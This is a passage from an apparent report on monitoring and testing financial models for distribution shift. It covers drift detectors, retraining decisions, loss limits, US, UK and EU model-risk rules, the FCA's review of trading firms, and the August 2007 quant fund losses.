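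The missing link matters because PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. If two samples of sizes $n$ and $m$ come from the same population, then approximately

$$\text{PSI}\sim\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

as *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) states. For ten bins, this gives:

| Size of each sample | Average PSI with no shift | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Level exceeded 5% of the time |
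|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 0.0036 | almost 0 | 0.0068 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | almost 0 | 0.00034 |

With ten bins and 200 records in each sample, the population stability index (PSI) exceeds its lower threshold of 0.1 in about a third of checks even when the underlying distribution hasn't changed. With 100,000 records in each sample, if five bins rise from 10% to 11% of records and the other five fall from 10% to 9%, the PSI is only 0.01. But that is about 30 times the level that chance alone would exceed in 5% of checks.

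The formula can underestimate false alarms in small samples. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran monitors for 30 simulated days on census income data that had not changed. With batches of 100 records and an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. The formula would predict only about seven alarm days, even if any of the 14 variables could trigger an alarm. Nearly empty bins probably explain much of the gap, since the approximation breaks down when a bin has few expected records. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) recommends merging such bins or using an exact test. With batches of 200 records, Singh found only 1.6 false-alarm days.

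An analyst can use simulation to set a limit in place of the fixed marks. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes drawing many samples from the reference distribution, calculating the statistic for each, and using a high percentile as the limit. This controls false alarms but makes the monitor too sensitive for large lenders. In the paper's example, a change from 50% to 50.5% men among 100,000 customers is statistically significant, though few lenders would care.

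Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask whether the change exceeds a tolerable amount, but their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 customers in 20 equal categories of 500, a shift equivalent to about 31 customers per category is enough to call for rebuilding the model. It would make more sense to base the tolerance on the damage a shift can do, and they provide a useful formula for this. If default rates within the categories stay the same and no category's share moves by more than $\delta$, the portfolio's default rate changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the categories' default rates. With five categories whose default rates add up to 20%, a tolerance of five percentage points allows a change of at most one point.

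PSI gives no such guide to damage, because it doesn't include the model's accuracy in each bin. Model B underestimates the risk of irregular earners. If their share rises from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08, which is below the customary threshold for action. Yet the ratio of actual to predicted defaults rises from 1.2 to 1.38, close to the failure limit of 1.5. A much larger shift between two groups that the model predicts equally well would do no harm.

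### Why input monitors miss concept drift

PSI depends only on $P(x)$, so it cannot detect a doubling of every group's default rate if the mix of applicants stays the same. In the concept-drift case from the first table of default rates, the actual rate doubled from 2.8% to 5.6%, while Model B kept predicting 2.3%. More elaborate input monitors have the same limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites the general result that, without outcomes, a monitor can detect only changes in $P(x)$.

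Some software estimates a model's current accuracy from the model's own predicted probabilities. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes one such method and notes that it assumes the probabilities are correct. In the concept-drift case, the method would report an expected default rate of 2.3%.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the problem in a simulation based on mental-health data. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while the input monitors gave no reliable signal. A monitor that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if outcomes arrived immediately. With realistic delays of months or years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

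Input monitors are still worth running, because they give the only early evidence of covariate shift and often catch broken data. The analyst should check each input as well as the final score because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, two inputs can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged.

### Waiting for outcomes

Model B's lender needs a year to see all the defaults from a quarter's loans, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports a delay of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Suppose 6% of borrowers default instead of the predicted 4%. By the time the first quarter's results are complete, the lender has made another 20,000 loans, with 400 more defaults than it expected. At $6,000 each, those extra defaults cost $2.4 million.

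Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier warning. If they let the lender recognise the problem one quarter later, the corresponding loss is $600,000. But the link between missed payments and default can change too. During the payment holidays of 2020, a borrower in trouble might have had no missed payments on record.

Delay alone only makes the estimate late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delay from the bias that arises when the model's decisions determine which outcomes become known. If Model B has become too strict about some group, the repayment records won't show it, because they leave out the people it rejected. The lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which provides evidence it can't get any other way. If 15% of 100 such borrowers default, the defaults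 cost about $90,000 before interest income.

Model A's owner sees a result every day, but daily results are noisy. Egger and Vestal (2025), in *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning*, compare a strategy's actual average result with its expected one. If $n$ independent trades have expected average $\mu$ and each result lies between $a$ and $b$, then

$$P(\text{average}\le\mu-t)\le e^{-2nt^2/(b-a)^2}$$

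Suppose Model A expects to earn 0.5% per trade, each result lies between −5% and +5%, and the average so far is zero. The bound falls to 5% only after 599 trades. The owner would need more than that, because most shares rise and fall together, so trades made on the same day are not independent. The bound also holds only for one check on a date chosen in advance, and an owner who checks every evening has many chances of a false alarm.

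### A detector that runs every day

Sequential detectors allow for daily checks. One of the simplest is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts at $M_0=0$ and updates a running total after each day's return $r_t$:

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})\,L_t,\qquad L_t=\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu^2-2\mu r_t}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$L_t$ is the probability density of the day's return if the model has lost its edge, divided by the density if the edge remains. With the edge intact, $\mu$ is the expected daily return and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily returns. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, a daily loss of one standard deviation multiplies the total by 1.10, and a gain of the same size multiplies it by 0.91. The detector raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches a threshold $A$.

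While the edge remains, $L_t$ averages 1, so the total rises by an average of one per day. On average, it therefore takes at least $A$ days to reach $A$ by chance, and a threshold of 1,260 means a false alarm about once every five years or less often. The cost of a higher threshold is a longer delay. If returns are normal and Model A's Sharpe ratio drops from 1.5 to 0 on the first day of monitoring, the approximate delays are:

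| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the lost edge |
|---|---|---|
| 252 | 1 year | 145 trading days |
| 1,260 | 5 years | 350 trading days |
| 5,040 | 20 years | 600 trading days |

A firm that runs twenty such models at the middle setting should expect about four false alarms a year.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended this kind of procedure to data that don't follow a known distribution. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) uses such a detector to decide when to retire a trading signal. Its threshold was also 1,260, fixed before the runs. The median delay on simulated decay was 204 to 322 days, depending on how the signal decayed. Real signals fade gradually, so nobody knows the true start date needed to measure a delay.

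Some kinds of drift take much longer to detect than others. When false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly proportional to $\ln A$ divided by the relative entropy between a day's returns after and before the change, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). This relative entropy is about 0.0045 nats a day for the lost edge and 0.81 for a doubling of volatility. A detector built for volatility would need only about ten trading days to catch the doubling, but Model A's owner may take more than a year to learn that the model no longer earns anything.

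Published detection rates also need careful reading. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), one monitor detected drift in all 810 simulated trading runs, but the simulation changed at a fixed date, which makes the task easier than finding gradual decay. *Scale or speed?* (2026) compares detectors of volatility changes more fairly. It sets each detector's threshold on separate data to meet the same limit on false alarms, then applies the detector once to the test data.

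### After an alarm

The firm should first look for a fault in the data, such as a supplier that now reports income per month instead of per year. Some real changes in the data are harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Every applicant then has one more enquiry on file, and a score that penalises enquiries rates them all as riskier.

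If the data are sound, the analyst compares actual with predicted defaults within each group of applicants. If each group still repays as before, the problem is covariate shift, and she may be able to correct the model with old records of the groups that have grown. Old records won't help much if the groups now repay differently.

The firm can reduce the model's positions while this work goes on. Suppose Model A normally earns $7.5 million a year. Halving its positions for a month would cost about $300,000 in lost profit if the alarm was false, far less than a $5 million loss. If the cause remains unclear, the firm can fall back to a simpler model, such as an older scorecard for Model B or a fixed mix of shares and cash for Model A. The fallback needs its own tests, and shadow running keeps it ready.

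Whether to refit depends on the costs. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes to retrain when

$$P(\text{shift})>\frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary refit}}{\text{cost of keeping an outdated model}}$$

If revalidating Model B costs $150,000 and an outdated model loses $600,000 a quarter, the lender should refit when it thinks a shift is more than 25% likely. This assumes the refit would remove the whole loss. If it would remove only half, the threshold rises to 50%. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the decision on forecasts of future performance. When no refit is likely to earn back its cost, the lender should retire the model.

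Refitting during a crisis can make a model worse. If 20 of the last 60 trading days had four times the usual volatility, they contribute about 89% of the sum of squared returns, so a model fitted by least squares learns mainly from those days. If Model A's developers had refitted it on 23 March 2020 to the previous month's data, it would probably have predicted further falls, but the S&P 500 rose almost 18% over the next three days. Lenders risked making their models too optimistic in 2020, because a model refitted while government support held down defaults could learn that losing a job has little effect on the risk of default. The American lending platform Upstart had reason to consider this problem when the support ended.

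Some parameters need quick updates. Abboud and colleagues' GARCH model had fewer VaR exceptions in early 2020 when they refitted it daily than when they froze it. A sensible compromise is to update the volatility estimate every day but change the rules for choosing shares only after the new version passes tests on both calm and crisis data.

A live record may be too short to show whether retraining a model helped. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) describes a share-ranking model that its developers retrained in response to alarms. The fourth version's training data included a period of tariff turmoil. The study reports a 13.7% loss in paper trading but does not use it to judge the strategy. The live monitoring covered only four weekly signals and one tariff episode.

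### Can hard limits replace wider testing?

Since monitoring is slow and simulated markets are imperfect, a firm might rely on hard limits instead. A loss limit works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the loss. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, loss limits and automatic halts prevented the crashes that false news otherwise caused.

A limit doesn't correct a faulty model. If Model A has lost its edge, the limit may stop it after an 8% loss, but it may lose another 8% if the owner restarts it without further tests. Model B can approve thousands of underpriced loans without breaking any limit on their number or size.

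Choosing the limit also requires the tests it was supposed to replace. The simplified Model A, with 60% of its capital in shares, has about a 0.7% chance of ending a 20-day period with a loss of more than 8%. If volatility doubles, the chance is 11%. A limit that almost never interrupts the model in a calm market would then often force it to sell after a fall, even if its choice of shares was still good. To judge whether that is acceptable, the owner has to estimate how often it would happen and what the sales would cost.

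The calculation changes again when many firms have similar limits. Suppose ten market makers supply equal shares of the buy orders for a company's stock, and six reach their loss limits and withdraw. If a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to the buy orders available, a sale that would have lowered the price by 1% now lowers it by 2.5%. The larger drop can push the other four to their limits too.

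The FCA text requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading. But a firm will underestimate the risk of disorder if it tests its own shutdown while assuming everyone else keeps trading. To study this risk, a tester can give every dealer in an agent-based market simulation a loss limit, then compare how far prices fall with the limits on and off.

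## What rules require and what firms are found to do

Banking supervisors oversee how banks test credit and risk models, and markets regulators oversee how firms test trading algorithms. Some of their texts are binding rules, and others are guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law.

### The American guidance of 2011

For fifteen years, the main American text on testing bank models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. Its attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), advised banks to test each model under many different market conditions, including some that people wouldn't normally expect, and to try extreme input values to find where the model stops working.

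The FDIC, the third federal bank regulator, adopted the same text in 2017 with technical changes. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends sensitivity analysis, in which a tester changes inputs slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions that single changes miss. The guidance also says banks benefit from "model stress testing", which means running the model over a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find where it stays accurate and stable. Such testing is close to a stress test in the machine-learning sense.

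Sensitivity analysis can't show whether a prediction is right. Suppose a tester raises an applicant's debts by 5%, and Model B's predicted probability of default rises from 4.0% to 4.2%. The model looks stable, but the tester hasn't learned whether 4.2% of such applicants default. Concept drift can make a model's predictions wrong even if the model responds smoothly to every input.

Under the FDIC text, banks should repeat these checks periodically after a model's release. If a model works only within certain limits, they should watch for inputs that approach those limits. For example, a bank that has tested Model B only on applicants with debts of up to 45% of their income should track how many new applicants are close to 45%. For models with long forecast horizons, the text recommends using early-warning measures soon after release. Model B's lender, for example, could track missed payments.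 For VaR models, the text advises banks to check both how many exceptions there are and whether they cluster, which is a common sign of distribution shift.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, told banks to review each model at least once a year. In this review, a bank could simply confirm that its earlier validation still held. The regulators considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at fixed intervals, but didn't specify their length.

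Nothing in the 2011 guidance asked banks to estimate how often a model would fail.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve version no longer mentions extreme inputs, sensitivity analysis or scenarios outside ordinary expectations.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development | Varied market conditions, including unusual ones; extreme inputs | May include data from outside the sample or from another period, alternative assumptions, and checks on data quality |
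| Sensitivity analysis and model stress testing | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring | Regular tests, repeated sensitivity checks, a watch on inputs near the model's limits | Checks on whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Possible when, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Possible when, for example, a business need is urgent, with other controls |

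The new guidance still covers testing on past data, including out-of-time tests, which use data from a different period than the training data. A bank can still test for changes that its past data don't contain, and the regulators say the rigor of testing should match a model's complexity and importance. But the guidance no longer explicitly recommends testing extreme inputs, so an examiner who wants a bank to do this can't cite a recommendation there.

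The 2026 text also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying with it. According to a footnote, regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner would therefore have to show that leaving out a test was unsafe or unlawful, which is harder than showing that it departed from guidance.

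OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. The regulators wanted an approach based on each bank's risks, size and complexity. There is a reasonable case for this. If a bank has 400 models and 20 validators who each work 200 days a year, dividing their time equally gives each model ten days. The bank might do better to spend two days on a minor model and sixty on the one that prices its mortgages.

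However, a yearly review can catch a model that has become important without anyone noticing. The new guidance partly covers this by suggesting that banks monitor the conditions that could turn a minor model into a major one. Neither the letter nor the bulletin gives a specific reason for dropping the advice on extreme inputs, and a risk-based approach doesn't require dropping it, since the regulators could have kept it for important models only.

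They expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already relaxed its supervision of smaller banks. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reported that the OCC would no longer give a community bank negative feedback solely because of how often or how widely it validated its models. The OCC also said that its guidance had never required these banks to validate models every year. This is consistent with the 2011 wording, which called for a yearly review but not a yearly validation.

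Binding capital rules are separate from this guidance. For instance, banks that use VaR models to calculate required capital still have to count exceptions. The market-risk capital rule that US regulators adopted in 2012 also required banks to review those models at least once a year. No such rule covers a model that only decides which loans to approve, so the loss of the yearly review matters more for Model B than for a bank's VaR model.

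### Generative models and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The regulators say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. The guidance applies to Model B if it is a conventional statistical score, but not to a language model that the bank uses to assess applications.

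Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. In April the regulators promised to request public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had nonetheless begun asking banks to map their AI use in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had controls such as kill switches, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The questions it describes are more about vendors, data access and human oversight than about testing under changed data.

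In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI systems. The title uses the US government's new term for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says the framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may look for kill switches, tested fallback procedures, and evidence from adversarial and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications.

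Examiners now have a text that mentions adversarial tests for a bank's language model, but the guidance for its conventional credit score doesn't mention them. This is odd, because applicants and brokers have good reasons to manipulate either one.

### Supervisors in Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for managing model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use internal models to calculate required capital. It covers their other models too, and the banks must assess themselves against the principles every year.

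SS1/23 is closer to the 2011 American guidance than to the guidance that replaced it. The PRA expects banks to test models on real observations from varied economic conditions, and to use plausible future scenarios to find how far conditions can change before performance becomes unacceptable. This is one of the clearest official requests for testing under distribution shift, though banks choose the scenarios and don't have to estimate how likely they are.

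In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models. That December, it described good practices that some of them used, including comparing a model's performance across periods, changing its inputs, and trying inputs outside the usual range of the training data. It didn't report how many banks used each test or how often models failed.

### Rules for trading algorithms

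The EU's rules on testing trading algorithms are binding. They are in RTS 6, the short name for Delegated Regulation 2017/589, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The main testing duties are:

| Article | What the firm must do | Does it test the algorithm under changed data? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before release or a substantial update, test that the algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets | Yes, but the firm chooses the stress |
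| 6 | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the trading venue's system | No |
| 7 | Test in an environment separate from live trading | No, this only keeps tests from affecting the market |
| 8 | At release, limit the algorithm's orders, positions, instruments and venues | No, this limits the damage |
| 9 | Assess and validate its systems and controls every year | Only if the firm's own tests do |
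| 10 | As part of the yearly assessment, test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months | No, these tests measure capacity |

The volume tests in Article 10 check a system's capacity, not its response to distribution shift, although the regulation calls them stress testing. Suppose a firm's system handled at most 40,000 messages in a day over the past six months. The firm has to show that the system can handle 80,000. It could do this by replaying a day of ordinary prices with the volume raised to that level. Passing would show that the system won't slow down or crash at that load, but not whether the algorithm would keep buying as the market fell.

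Even as a test of capacity, the doubling is less demanding if the past six months were calm. If a crisis brings 150,000 messages in a day, the firm in this example will have tested its systems at only about half that load.

Article 5 is the part of RTS 6 that matters most for distribution shift, but it does not define "stressed" numerically. One firm could therefore replay the worst week of March 2020 while another replays a mildly volatile afternoon. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 adds advice on retesting after retraining, but it is guidance for national supervisors and does not specify which scenarios to use.

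The main American rule in this area is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It requires brokers that have access to an exchange, or provide it to others, to set credit or capital limits in advance and to block orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

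The rule applies to the owner of Model A only through its broker. The broker can stop an order for ten times the intended number of shares, but it does not have to check whether the model would choose the wrong shares after a change in the market. In a 2015 list of suggested practices, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommended that brokers test algorithmic strategies before using them, but it did not require the tests.

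### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The best public evidence on how trading firms apply these rules comes from the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British markets regulator. The review covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data, and met the firms to discuss some areas in more detail.

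The firms differed most in how they stress-tested algorithms. Some simulated theoretical trading scenarios, some replayed historical periods of market stress, and others did both. Using both makes sense because a replay includes only changes that have already happened, and a theoretical scenario includes only changes that someone has imagined.

Some firms put considerable resources into simulation and used a wide variety of stress scenarios. They ran tests frequently, not just before a release or a material change. Some quickly added new episodes of market stress to their test data. This helps test for distribution shift, but firms can add an episode only after the algorithm has traded through it.

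At other firms, testing lacked sophistication or didn't seem to cover a wide range of market scenarios. Some tested without formal documented procedures. Their results are hard to trust because an outsider can't check whether the firm chose the failure criterion before seeing the results.

Most of the firms used their own algorithms and test environments, but those that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. Some of these firms also didn't understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. A supplier can't test every combination of limits, data feeds and other algorithms that a client will use, but the client could run its own scenarios without access to the code, as the testers of ACAS X did.

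The FCA also found that some firms mainly tested whether the algorithm worked, and considered market conduct risks more thoroughly after trading than before it. If an algorithm tested this way learned to place orders that resembled spoofing, the firm might not discover it until the orders had reached the market.

The results for pre-trade controls were better. All ten firms had adequate controls, usually with limits adjusted to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. There were some weaknesses in how firms assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well.

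The firms also introduced algorithms slowly and in stages, sending small pilot trades to check each algorithm's behaviour. Many reviewed an existing algorithm as strictly as a new one when they took it to a new market. This is a sensible response to a predictable shift, because a model's record in one market can be weak evidence about another.

These firms seem to have been better at limiting the damage from a bad algorithm than at finding out beforehand when an algorithm would go bad. The FCA acknowledged that many firms had strong controls but still insisted that firms test algorithms properly before release.

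### How much ten firms can show

The FCA mostly reported its findings with words such as "some" and "most". Its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), gave one number, disclosing that the FCA had used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has met a requirement or will do so. The FCA didn't specify the requirements, so the attestations may have had nothing to do with simulation.

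The FCA chose a mix of large, medium and small firms and didn't describe the selection as random. If the ten firms were a random sample from a large group, a finding of two in ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Even the finding that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls would be compatible with about a quarter of all firms lacking them. Since the sample may not be random, these intervals may be too narrow.

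The review also covered only principal trading firms. Banks and hedge funds may test differently, and an owner of slow models such as Model A has different problems from a firm that trades thousands of times a day. The FCA assessed the firms' documents and procedures but did not publish how often any algorithm failed a test. A firm with excellent procedures could still use a generator that produces too few crashes.

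An earlier FCA review, in 2018, found that firms needed to improve how they documented development and testing. By 2025, the self-assessments were better and most firms understood the requirements well. These findings show progress in record-keeping, but they are indirect evidence about the tests themselves. The FCA said in its September 2025 reply that it had made no further data requests since completing the review.

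### What surveys count

Surveys cover more firms but give less detail about testing. When the Bank of England and the FCA first surveyed machine learning in British finance in 2019, 106 firms answered. Firms most often validated models by monitoring their outcomes and comparing them with benchmarks. Both are useful, but neither tests a model under conditions that haven't occurred yet.

Of the 118 firms that responded to the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, 75% already used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. This makes testing more important, since a firm that can't explain how a model works has to rely more on observing what it does.

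The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents markets regulators, has also surveyed uses of AI and the risks they create. None of these surveys reports how many firms run Monte Carlo-style tests on a fixed model or gives comparable figures for how many search for damaging inputs.

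The survey would need to ask separately whether a bank runs its models on simulated data that differ from the data used to fit them. A bank's use of Monte Carlo wouldn't show that it does, because almost any large bank uses the method for pricing or VaR.

Firms may well test more than they publish. A trading firm that revealed which markets made its algorithm lose money would help its rivals, and a lender that published how applicants could fool its score would attract more applicants who did so. The FCA found extensive simulation at some firms and weak testing at others, and outsiders would otherwise have known about neither. The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that firms don't run them, and it isn't evidence that they do.

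### Requirements and practice at each step

The table covers the American, British and EU texts described above. It separates binding duties from guidance, because a bank can drop a recommended test more easily than a required one.

| Step | What regulators require or recommend | What they or others have observed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on past data | Required for VaR models used to set capital; recommended for other US bank models | Banks report VaR exceptions; walk-forward is the most common test of investment strategies | How many failed versions developers discard before showing the best one |
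| Chosen crisis scenarios | RTS 6 requires tests for stressed markets; SS1/23 recommends future scenarios; the US dropped similar advice in 2026 | The FCA found theoretical scenarios, historical ones or both, and too narrow a range at some firms | Which scenarios firms use and how often their models fail them |
| Monte Carlo-style tests | None of these texts requires a failure rate with a margin of error | No survey described above counts them | How many firms run them privately, and how good their generators are |
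| Manipulated inputs | The OCC framework mentions adversarial tests, mainly for generative and agentic systems, without requiring them | Researchers have fooled trading and credit models in experiments | How many firms search for such inputs before criminals or rivals do |
| Release in steps | RTS 6 requires limits at release | The FCA found slow, staged releases with small pilot trades | How well pilot trades predict costs and losses at full size |
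| Order limits and kill switches | RTS 6 requires both; the US market access rule requires order limits | All ten firms in the FCA review had adequate pre-trade controls | What happens when many firms reach their limits together |
| Monitoring for drift | Recommended for US bank models; RTS 6 requires monitoring of live orders, which needn't measure a model's accuracy | Outcome monitoring was among the most common validation methods in Britain in 2019 | How long firms take to detect drift and how many alarms are false |
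| Regular review | RTS 6 requires a yearly self-assessment; the US dropped its recommendation of a yearly review for bank models in general | Self-assessments at British trading firms have improved since 2018 | Whether US banks now review their models less often |

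## Failures of trading systems in live markets

Unlike rules and surveys, failures in live trading can sometimes show which tests would have prevented a loss. To learn from a failure, a tester needs to know what changed, what the firm had tested, how much it lost and which test would probably have revealed the weakness.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had the worst losses in their history. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they balanced shares they owned against shares they had sold short, so a move in the whole market should have had little effect on them.

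The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple market-neutral strategy to see whether it would have suffered in the same way. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With $N$ companies, the position in company $i$ on day $t$ is

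$$w_{i,t}=-\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1}-R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the company's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the companies. The strategy makes money if yesterday's losers recover and yesterday's winners fall back. It loses money if prices keep moving in the same direction.

Before trading costs, the strategy was profitable in every year from 1995 to 2006, and its lowest annual Sharpe ratio was 3.46. But its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into such strategies. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund in 2006 would have needed leverage of about eight to one, which means that $25 million of capital supported $100 million of shares owned and $100 million sold short. The results for the week were:

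| Day | Strategy, ordinary leverage (2:1) | Strategy, 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At eight-to-one leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. That loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke at the time of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so these numbers mostly show that volatility in calm years was a bad measure of the risk.

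### The evidence for a common unwinding

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and that the sale moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses.

The strategy loses whenever prices trend, so its losses alone don't show who was selling, but other details support the explanation. Share indexes rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary investors were probably not selling heavily. The losses were largest among medium-sized companies, which suited these funds best because the smallest companies were hard to trade in volume and the largest offered little profit. The rebound on Friday also suggests that the selling had pushed prices away from their usual levels only temporarily, since prices would have had no reason to reverse if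 the strategy's forecasts had stopped working for good.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) found more evidence in records of individual trades. They ranked companies by five measures that quantitative funds commonly used, such as book value relative to share price. In early August, these rankings explained over 10% of the differences in trading activity between companies, a share that had never passed 5% before July. Price movements suggested an unwinding on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on 6 August from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

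Traders who normally absorb such selling also seem to have withdrawn. A simulated strategy that bought and sold every five minutes earned an average of 0.04% to 0.07% per trade on the first three days of August, but lost 0.19% per trade on 8 August. A version of the daily strategy would have earned 8.2% by taking positions that day and holding them for five days. Khandani and Lo suspect that fast-trading hedge funds reduced their capital after losing money on 6 and 7 August.

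They call their evidence indirect and their hypotheses tentative. In 2007, they thought industry insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even the funds involved had a complete view of it.

### Which test would have caught it

For three days, other traders changed the relation between one day's returns and the next, a type of distribution shift called concept drift. Outsiders don't know what the funds had tested, but the simulated strategy would have easily passed a backtest. It would also have passed a replay of the most obvious crisis, August and September 1998, when the hedge fund LTCM almost collapsed. At eight-to-one leverage, the strategy's largest fall in value in those months would have been about 8%, within the 10% limit used for Model A.

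A simple reverse stress test would probably have exposed the danger. At eight-to-one leverage, the fund loses 10% of its capital if every position moves against it by 1.25%. A risk manager would then have asked what could move all the positions at once, and a rival selling the same portfolio is one of the few plausible answers. To estimate how likely that is, she would need a simulated market in which many funds use the strategy, and a rough estimate of how many real funds do.

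A loss limit would have made the week worse for a fund that could otherwise have held on:

| What the fund does | Result for the week at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|
| Keeps its full positions | −5.5% |
| Halves them at Wednesday's close | −9.0% |
| Sells everything at Wednesday's close | −13.7% |
| Sells everything at Thursday's close | −23.6% |

A limit of 8%, checked at each close, would have forced the fund to sell everything on Wednesday. The table also leaves out the effect of the fund's own selling, which probably would have moved prices further that week. But funds could keep their positions only if their lenders allowed it, and nobody knew on Wednesday that prices would recover on Friday.

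### The losses of 2020

FA Magazine reports that the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies' three funds for outside investors lost 19%, 31% and 32% in 2020. Its fund for employees and insiders reportedly gained 76%, so the changed market didn't hurt all of the firm's models.

Renaissance blamed its hedging. It decided how much market exposure to keep using beta models, which estimated how strongly a portfolio would move with the whole market. Weiss, in *Renaissance says quant models misfired during March mayhem*, reports that the firm admitted on 30 March that these models had not performed as expected. Bloomberg's *Renaissance clients pull out after firm’s rotten run of results* reports that the firm later told clients its funds had too little hedging in the March crash and too much in the rebound from April to June, because the models had "overcompensated".

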